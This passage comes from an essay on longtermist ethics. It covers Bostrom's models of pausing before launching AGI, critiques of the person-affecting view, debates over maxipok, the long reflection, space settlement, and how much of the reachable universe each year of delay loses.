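The pace of safety work probably varies. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, is ready to launch, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can run it in a restricted setting, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, with a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

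In one version of his model, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after AGI exists, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years, then falls by less than a quarter over the next five. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause is therefore 1.3 years. For a starting risk of 5 per cent it is under four months, and for 80 per cent or more it is a little over six years.

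Getting to AGI sooner means reaching this productive period sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take another 20 years, with the risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year until then. If developers could have AGI today, the best plan for people now alive would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before putting it into general use.

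This is a good argument for saving some caution for the end, when it may achieve most, but it assumes that the leading developer will be able to pause before launch. Bostrom says that the leader could use up its lead on extra precautions, and that this kind of pause is relatively attractive because nobody has to enforce it. He also says that any lead is currently a few months, which is shorter than the pause his model favours. In the example, hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years means launching at a risk of about 26 per cent. If competition makes the pause impossible, the risk is 50 per cent. Taking the full 20 years and then pausing for 11 months would reduce the risk to about 10 per cent, but many people now alive would die before the launch.

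Nobody will know the true risk this precisely, so Bostrom also models safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers then need a policy for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both cases if the developers are willing and able to act on a failed test.

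The best pause also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom considers a case where medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. If AGI is already available, the initial risk is 50 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best pause would be about 15 years.

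One reader objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to slow ageing soon. This is a real gap, because people in their thirties have much less reason to gamble on AI if that chance is good. Other readers made a similar point about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, people who die during a pause could still benefit from AI after being revived. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. But he said that longevity medicine had advanced slowly so far, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though there is a decent chance that today's methods already preserve enough for revival.

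### How a pause can go wrong

A real pause in AI development might do nothing useful or never end, unlike a pause in a model, which ends on the right day. Bostrom's paper lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If a government exempts national security, the work may move to the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Secret projects might continue in the countries least willing to cooperate. If researchers keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends, before society has had time to adapt to weaker systems.

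The dangers also depend on who imposes the pause. A single developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it results from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be more effective because the work could not continue elsewhere, but this would also make it more likely to become permanent. The powers needed to enforce it could also help create a global tyranny. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

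One reader replied that most of this list describes failed pauses, which are not an argument against a successful one. This is a fair point, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the kind of pause they are likely to get.

The basic model doesn't postpone the launch forever, because its rule is to launch once the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. Another reader had worried that if the best wait is three years today, it might still be three years when people run the model again next year. Bostrom does describe a similar problem that could happen in practice. Like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, people might decide every time the date arrives that today is too soon. Or the decision might always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who would personally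 be better off waiting a few more decades. By then, others in the same position will have replaced them.

### Consent, children and the 97 per cent

The paper alarmed many people who had learned about existential risk from Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, and says he has nightmares about policymakers reading this paper. He notes that Bostrom explicitly sets aside future generations, but considers this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

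Bostrom qualifies his argument a good deal. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a "moral parliament", in which several moral views are each given some weight, and thinks it is useful to work out what each implies, which is normal practice in philosophy. But critics could fairly point to unqualified sentences in the paper, including the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence. A hurried reader could easily take that claim as his overall verdict.

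The surgery analogy also raises the question of consent. Surgeons don't operate on competent adults who refuse, however good the odds. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a momentous step, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about this. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1. When a LessWrong reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient has the final say but can still use an analysis of the options. He also expects the real decision to come out of processes that are far from ideal, so he wants to know which way to nudge them.

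That argument justifies the analysis, but it doesn't justify a launch without consent. If most people would refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy, they may be confused, or they may want things that the model doesn't count.

Jan Kulveit, the reader who made that complaint, noted for example that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. In the paper, Bostrom argues that love between generations roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers. This works reasonably well for living relatives, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because no opposing wish balances it. Bostrom conceded that this wish belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but he hasn't written one.

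People disagree about how strong the wish is. One reader called the paper's moral view sociopathic. He said that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another replied that people are having fewer children than ever and spend their money on the children they already have. He also cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people don't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

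A good test of the pure person-affecting view is to apply it to our ancestors, as one of these critics suggested. Imagine a medieval king had an elixir with a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone alive another 1,400 years and a 96 per cent chance of killing them all. Under Bostrom's first model, using the elixir would have raised their life expectancy, but we would almost certainly never have been born. Most of us are glad that nobody made that choice, and not only for our own sakes.

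Another reader challenged the 97 per cent figure by changing who bears the risk. Bostrom says in a note that the risk of catastrophe could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is no worse than the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but it is better than the first for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

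Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and his later models include more of what matters. He added that there may be good reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that raising life expectancy isn't enough to justify a gamble. In the later models he still measures success by how long and how well living people can expect to live, so those models have the same weakness at lower levels of risk.

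The average can mislead in other ways. If superintelligence gave 1,400 years to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom discusses at length who would want an early launch but leaves aside most questions about who would benefit. His models also treat immediate death as the worst outcome. One reader thought it more likely that the powerful would gain control of AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a very long life could also be very bad, that risk counts against the launch, and it counts more the longer people might live.

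### Eight months or thirty years

Binder had already found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles with AI than would be best for humanity. Bostrom's formula gives a rough idea of how large this conflict between private and shared interests is in the earlier example, where the launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by about a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year.

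| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 11 years | Launch after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| People now alive who survive until the launch | 98% | 76% | 47% |
| Remaining life expectancy of people now alive | 1,120 years | 1,010 years | 680 years |
| Humanity's overall chance of success | 81% | 93% | 96% |

The middle column comes from a LessWrong reader who asked how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which removes about two thirds of the launch risk, and they could still expect to live for another thousand years. So a person can want a much longer wait than is optimal in Bostrom's model without accepting the total view or anything close to it.

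On the total view, waiting 30 years is clearly the better of the two outer columns. It raises humanity's chance of success by about 15 percentage points, and if the future could last a billion years, that gain is worth a delay of about 150 million years. But a person alive today would lose about 440 years of expected life by waiting, and more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

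## The case that what expands matters more than when

A launch that killed nobody counted as a success in the comparison between waiting eight months and waiting thirty years, whatever people did afterwards. But two civilisations could start colonising space on the same day, with the same technology, and differ enormously in how well their members live. Some longtermists think this difference matters far more than when they leave, and that it may matter as much as whether humanity survives to leave at all.

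### Changes that last

Beckstead argued in 2013 that Bostrom had drawn too narrow a conclusion from the size of the future. Curing a blind child helps the child and may help the child's country develop slightly sooner. But some actions permanently change the course of history, and Beckstead calls these trajectory changes. Edison's light bulb wasn't one, because somebody else would soon have invented it. The American Constitution is a better candidate, because its drafters could easily have written a different document and later generations have found it hard to alter.

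Preventing extinction would be an extreme trajectory change. But if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, smaller lasting changes will also affect an astronomical number of lives, and his argument gives no reason to ignore them.

Suppose again that humanity could use the stars for a billion years. Settling them a year late would lose a billionth of their value. A reform that made each of those years 1 per cent better would make up for a delay of about 10 million years. Beckstead mentions a change in social norms that makes the future one millionth better, and even that would make up for a delay of a thousand years. These figures don't depend on the odds of survival, because an early start and a better civilisation both have value only if humanity survives.

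Conversely, speeding up expansion by a year does more harm than good if it makes the civilisation that expands even two billionths worse.

The hard part is finding a reform whose effects will last. Nobody in the first century could have predicted the consequences of Jesus's life. Beckstead therefore leans towards broad measures such as better education, science and government, which might produce many small improvements that nobody has to foresee. He admits that claims about how ordinary good works alter the distant future are very speculative.

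Bostrom replied by email that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. He accepted that we would need a more complicated calculation if futures vary more smoothly.

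### Whether good futures are all alike

*Beyond Existential Risk* is largely a reply to that suggestion. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the view that, whatever we do, almost every future we might get is either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. If Dichotomy is true, only the probability of catastrophe is worth changing, as maxipok recommends, but following maxipok could do harm if Dichotomy is false.

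In their example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently, and this would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The effect of any choice is then:

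gain = (new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K)

If K starts at 1, the world government adds 0.01 by improving the odds of survival and subtracts 0.05 by making the surviving civilisation worse. The net loss of 0.04 equals the loss from delaying settlement by about 40 million years, yet the world government is the better choice under maxipok.

MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for believing Dichotomy. One is that decent civilisations might all converge on the best way to live. But they ask us to imagine an immortal dictator of the world, who could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Another is that immensely rich people might run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to be the richest person alive, have no natural limit when many people share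 them. Unselfish people can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

Another possible reason is that value has a low ceiling, so any pleasant future gets close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy civilisation around one star is nearly as good as things can get, even a tiny chance of a universe full of suffering could outweigh it and make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would not support maxipok.

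The most interesting reason to think that what expands matters more than when is that the best use of resources might be at least a thousand times better than any likely alternative. A civilisation would then either aim for that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. There is some evidence that experiences vary this widely. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

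They argue that, even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide space between them. If people who put resources to the best use control 40 per cent of the galaxies, the future achieves about 40 per cent of its potential. Raising their share to 41 per cent would be an enormous gain, even without preventing any catastrophe.

One reader objected that a division among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect, because their good and bad choices would average out. Most futures would then be about equally valuable, so the priority would be to survive until the division. This would be right if the groups chose independently, but settlers who all came from the same planet within a few decades would probably share many of its mistakes.

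### How easy it is to miss the best futures

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill make the positive case that surviving futures will differ greatly in value. The essay was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to navigate the arrival of advanced AI. It describes an apparent utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with hardly any war, cruelty or environmental damage. On many moral views, this world would still be seriously flawed. On the total view, for example, it is far too small. Even a paradise that filled the Milky Way would use only one of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could reach.

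Other flaws might be invisible to the people living there. If they own conscious computer programs and treat them as tools, most minds in that world could have much worse lives than they might have had. Giving such programs the vote could also be a mistake, if they soon outnumber humans and something about human values matters. A civilisation might also fill space with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be wonderful if only pleasure matters but a terrible waste if other things matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that in past societies that practised slavery and subjugated women, most people saw nothing wrong.

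They suggest that the value of a future may be more like the product of several important factors than their sum. Suppose a civilisation scores 90 per cent on four factors and 10 per cent on a fifth. Its average score is 74 per cent, but multiplying the scores gives less than 7 per cent. If the five factors vary independently and every score from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the expected product is about 3 per cent.

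A defender of easier utopias would reject this model's assumption. Someone who thinks freedom is still worth a lot in a society with little variety would add the scores instead of multiplying them, or do something in between. But the model describes some goods fairly well. For example, a person with a loving family, a fine job and severe depression may be much worse off than the average of the three would suggest.

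MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives illustrative numbers close to his own views. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, the future would on average achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. On these numbers, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. The table shows how much various changes would add to this expected value, and how long a delay would have to be to cancel each gain if the future lasts a billion years.

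| Change | Gain in expected value | Delay that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Settle space a year sooner | less than 0.00000001 points | 1 year |
| Make surviving futures 1% better than they would have been | 0.08 points | 10 million years |
| Raise the chance of survival from 80% to 81% | 0.1 points | 12 million years |
| Remove all risk to survival | 2 points | 200 million years |
| Raise the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% | 2 points | 200 million years |
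| Make surviving futures as good as possible | 72 points | 900 million years |

On these numbers, the failure of surviving futures to reach their potential is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

However, a problem's size is a poor guide to how much anyone can do about it. People know how to look for asteroids and stockpile vaccines, but nobody has a tested way to raise the value of the next billion years from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best feasible value, or to check afterwards whether it worked. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and because of it he puts improving the future only in the same range of priority as protecting it.

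Some readers thought that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so the test is whether it is more useful than the alternatives, not whether it is true. One of these readers suspected that most lasting mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. Another noted that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on which values to make permanent.

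This is a good defence of maxipok in ordinary use, but it doesn't help in cases like the world government, where the rule gives the wrong answer on an important decision. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work instead on "grand challenges", which Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, describes as events where our decisions could alter the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This alternative has its own difficulty, because judging whether a treaty would make the next billion years 0.1 per cent better is harder than recognising a threat of extinction.

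### What early settlers could make permanent

Most reforms don't last a thousand years, let alone a billion. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, trajectory changes are worth little and survival matters most. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot.

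He thinks that advanced technology could remove the main causes of change. Rulers have always died, and their successors have always wanted something different. A ruler who didn't age, or who could choose the next generation's values, wouldn't have this problem. A government could also have an AI enforce a constitution, keep copies of the AI in many places, and regularly consult the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. A regime might not need all this at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to develop ways to last another twenty, and so on.

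Settling space could lock in the distribution of power in a simpler way. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one could perhaps defend it against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of the stars could last as long as the stars do. If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, whoever is most powerful when the ships leave will keep that advantage, and an auction would do the same for whoever is richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up industry, because launching small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

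This makes the date of settlement matter for a reason unrelated to wasted starlight. If the ships leave in 2060, the governments and beliefs of 2060 will shape the galaxies. Someone who expects those of 2160 to be better has a reason to wait a century, while someone who fears that democracy is in decline has a reason to go sooner.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own guess, and it relies heavily on AI arriving soon and keeping its goals for an extremely long time. One reader doubted that AI would keep its goals that long, because an AI that continues to learn about the world may come to understand its instructions differently.

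Another civilisation might also replace ours if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would someday settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. If those replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75 per cent less than it first appears. That figure leaves out the few hundred million years a new species might need to evolve, a delay that would lose a substantial part of a billion-year future.

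Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends keeping options open in the near term. Countries could ban or restrict claims on space resources, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty might forbid travel beyond the solar system without international consent. Major laws could expire unless people renewed them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to do after 19 years. MacAskill, who wrote the essay, warns that he hasn't examined these ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided. The restriction on interstellar travel looks like one of the better ones, since countries would give up almost nothing today by agreeing to it and hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it yet.

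### Thinking before leaving

The most ambitious way to keep options open is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. *What is existential security* sets out Ord's three-part plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe from existential risk, then reflects, then achieves its potential. Ord has suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

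Delaying colonisation by ten thousand years for the debate would be a small loss by the standards of astronomical waste. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, so the delay would be worthwhile if the debate made the future just 0.001 per cent better.

The danger of waiting is far more serious. If the background risk were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years of debate would be about one in 22,000. Even a risk of one in a million a year would add up to about 1 per cent over that time, and the debate would have to improve the future by about that much to be worthwhile. Ord's plan therefore makes sense only if humanity can become safe first.

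Stocker doubts that it can. Ending the threat of nuclear war might require a world government, and whether to create one is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to settle. He also asks why 500 generations would give up new technologies for the sake of people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Some group would be tempted to leave early and claim the galaxy, and others who expected this would have more reason to leave early themselves. He argues that preventing this would take authoritarian institutions.

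In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change usually results from countless small choices that point the same way, rather than one big decision. A government would have to control far more of life to prevent such change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

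In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader defended the long reflection by saying that the argument from astronomical waste itself supports waiting for millennia, because wiser people might see launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 as an existential catastrophe. Another defender thought that a society could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that almost nothing short of total extinction is strictly irreversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to undoing it.

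That answer is less convincing about settlement than about life on Earth. A radio message sent two years after a ship left at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 200 years to reach it, and the crew could ignore an order to turn back. A rule against claiming other stars would leave people free to change nearly everything else, so it would need far less control than Hanson describes. It would still need inspectors able to find every launch site, and some way to stop a government that refused to comply.

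In a forum comment, Kao suggests that settlers could leave without waiting and reflect during the journey, which might last for thousands or millions of years. If they decided that colonisation was wrong, they could turn back. But thousands of ships would have to reach that conclusion separately, and the crews with the most scruples would turn back, leaving those with the fewest to settle space.

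### When expansion itself is the danger

The critics discussed so far want a good civilisation to expand. Others doubt that expansion would be good at all. If they are right, the delay that Bostrom counts as a loss might be a gain.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres made this argument in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, "Space colonization and suffering risks". Settlers scattered across space would evolve into different species with different cultures and beliefs. They would have powerful weapons and live too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each would have reason to fear a surprise attack, and so to attack first. Torres expects the resulting wars between worlds to cause immense suffering, and concludes that the longer we put off colonisation, the better.

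In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney points out that the rockets that carried people into space came from missile programmes, and that technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. He also thinks space colonies would be prone to tyranny, because whoever controls a colony's air supply has enormous power over everyone else there. He supports using space to monitor the environment and verify arms control, but wants humanity to give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

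The usual reply is that settlement would make humanity much harder to destroy. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that new existential risks are appearing so fast that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". Settling several independent worlds might be such a change. If each of ten worlds had a separate 50 per cent chance of destroying itself within a thousand years, the chance that all ten would perish is about 0.1 per cent.

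But the ten worlds would have to be truly separate. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of something that could reach them all, such as a war or a hostile AI, the overall risk is just over 5 per cent, and adding more worlds hardly lowers it. Torres and Deudney think that settlement would create such shared dangers. An advocate of settlement can best answer that star systems may be easy to defend, as MacAskill and Assadi believe. An attacker would have to hit targets light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Easy defence would make wars between stars less likely, but it would also stop anyone from rescuing the people of a star system whose rulers tortured them.

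More worlds also mean more chances for one to go horribly wrong. If each world has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of at least one tyranny is 40 per cent among ten worlds and 99 per cent among a hundred. The expected share of worlds that become tyrannies is 5 per cent in both cases. Whether the larger civilisation is better therefore depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

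Many people with suffering-focused views think it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh suffering, and some think no amount is enough. The essayist Brian Tomasik, for example, fears that settlers might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds. The table shows how common bad lives can be before settling space does more harm than good, if all good lives are equally good and a bad life outweighs a good one by a fixed factor.

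| Weight of one bad life compared with one good life | Share of bad lives at which settlement becomes harmful |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He still favours making good futures better, because he expects future people to miss chances to create happiness far more often than they create suffering. One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* added that few people would go on living lives they found worse than death if they were able to end them. This offers some reassurance about free adults, but none about animals or about digital minds whose owners can restart them.

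In his 2026 book *The Case Against The Stars*, Caleb Peppiatt proposes that nobody should begin effectively irreversible colonisation until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. This would rule out seeding distant planets with microbes, founding colonies that can expand without help, and launching probes that copy themselves. The demand is reasonable for seeding planets, because evolution on Earth has produced an enormous amount of pain and nobody could supervise it elsewhere. For human colonies, it may amount to a permanent ban, since no trial could show how a society will treat its weakest members a million years from now.

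Even for someone who expects settlement to be terrible, a short delay achieves little by itself. If a bad future would last a billion years, putting it off for a year prevents only a billionth of the suffering. Making that future 1 per cent less cruel would do as much good as putting it off for 10 million years. Never settling space would prevent all the suffering humanity might cause there, but it would also leave space open to others. If MacAskill is right that aliens may well arrive eventually, the case against settlement also depends on whether they would be kinder than we would.

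## How much of the reachable universe a year of delay loses

Most comparisons so far have assumed, for convenience, that humanity could use the stars for a billion years, so starting a year late would lose a billionth of what it could have had. Cosmology suggests a smaller loss of about one part in five billion a year, although it could be larger if somebody else is also trying to settle the stars.

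### An estimate from the age of the universe

Paul Christiano's blog post *Astronomical waste* (2013), which shares its title with Bostrom's paper, gives a rough limit on the loss without detailed physics. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

If natural processes destroyed a millionth of the universe's usable resources every year, what remained would halve about every 700,000 years, and practically nothing would be left after 10 billion years. But we can see billions of galaxies full of burning stars, so either the losses are far slower or they began very recently. It would be an odd coincidence if they had begun just as humanity developed spaceflight. The EA Forum entry on astronomical waste finds that the observed rates at which space expands and stars burn down fit this estimate.

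The argument is only a starting point, because some threats could arrive suddenly after billions of quiet years. The estimate is also subject to a selection effect, since nobody would be here to make it if something had already ruined our part of the universe. Direct measurements of the losses are therefore better where astronomers can make them.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving Earth now will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region is the reachable universe, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

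Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the volume shrinks by three times as large a fraction:

share lost per year = 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which matches the "about one part in five billion" that Ord (2020) gives for the yearly loss in *The Precipice*. The loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The table uses Ord's rounded estimates for longer delays.

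| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 40 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 400 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 16 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but 55 |

The 55 galaxies in the last row are the Milky Way and its neighbours in the Local Group. Gravity holds them together, so they will stay within reach however long we wait.

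On Ord's figures, the share of the remaining reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay falls only slightly, from one part in 5.5 billion today to one part in 5.8 billion in the distant future. At that rate, humanity would lose about half of the remaining galaxies every four billion years. The losses don't suddenly get worse after any year in the near future.

Most of what anyone could ever have reached from here is already out of reach. Light that left our location at the Big Bang could eventually have reached galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. The region reachable today has about 2 per cent of the volume within that distance, and about two thirds of the original volume was out of reach by the time the universe was a billion years old. The average loss over the history of the universe is about one part in 3.4 billion a year. Christiano's limit was therefore a little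 too low, but it was close for an argument that relied almost entirely on the age of the universe.

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says this fits the best measurements, but those measurements don't yet rule out the alternatives. If dark energy grows stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Humanity would then have less time, but a year would still be a tiny fraction of it unless the end were very close. If dark energy fades enough, travellers could reach an unlimited number of galaxies given enough time, and a year's delay would matter even less.

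### The light that nobody uses

Bostrom's picture of suns heating empty rooms describes a different loss, the fuel that stars burn before anyone can use it. Stars burn this fuel even in galaxies that stay within reach for billions of years, and his estimate of the lives forgone each second is based entirely on that burning.

Ord says that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light over their whole lives. A civilisation might be able to get far more energy by dropping matter into black holes. As the matter spirals in, it heats up and turns 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, which is at least 57 times as much as stars would have produced from the same mass.

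The Sun, for example, turns about one part in 14 trillion of its mass into light each year. If settlers could extract 5.7 per cent of a star's mass as energy, a year of unused sunlight would be about one part in 800 billion of the energy they could have extracted from the Sun. The yearly loss from galaxies moving out of reach is about 150 times as large.

Nobody knows how to build a power station around a black hole, so settlers might have to rely on starlight. A year's delay would then lose more, but the extra loss would be less than one part in five billion. It would be that large if every star were like the Sun, which has about five billion years left, and the total loss would then roughly double. The extra loss is smaller because even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. Today's Sun-like stars will have died by then whether the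 ships leave this year or next. Settlers who arrive that late will depend on stars that have formed since and on small red dwarfs, some of which burn for trillions of years.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Milan Ćirković used starlight to argue that delay causes an enormous loss. He later suggested, with Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, that an advanced civilisation might gather energy and other resources, then wait for the universe to cool before using them.

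Like Ćirković's earlier estimate, the proposal relies on colder computers needing less energy to erase each bit. The radiation that fills empty space limits how cold computers can easily get, and it cools as space expands. Ord explains that it will be about a trillion times colder in 500 billion years, so the same energy might then allow a trillion times as much computing. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature stops falling, and waiting longer brings no further benefit. By then the same energy could allow about 10³⁰ times as much computing as now.

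*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) warns that using resources too early could waste nearly all of their value. If that is right and lives can run on computers, then almost all the value of a galaxy comes from using it in the very distant future, and a settler who arrived tomorrow and immediately filled a galaxy with simulated people would waste most of it.

However, galaxies keep moving out of reach while the universe cools, so a civilisation that believed in the proposal would still want its ships to leave before too many galaxies were lost. It just wouldn't mind waiting to use the galaxies after its ships had claimed them.

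Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected to the proposal in 2019. They argued that a computer can get rid of its waste by passing the disorder to any physical system that isn't already as disordered as possible, instead of heating the radiation in empty space. Today's universe is full of such systems. One bit of order in such a system can erase one bit of error at any time, so cooling doesn't improve the exchange. Ord also doubts that anyone could build hardware that works at such low temperatures.

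If the objection is correct, settlers have no reason to wait a trillion years, but the loss from a year of delay hardly changes, because most of a galaxy's mass will still be there next year. The dispute matters much more for how settlers should use their energy than for when they should set out.

### Faster ships or earlier ships

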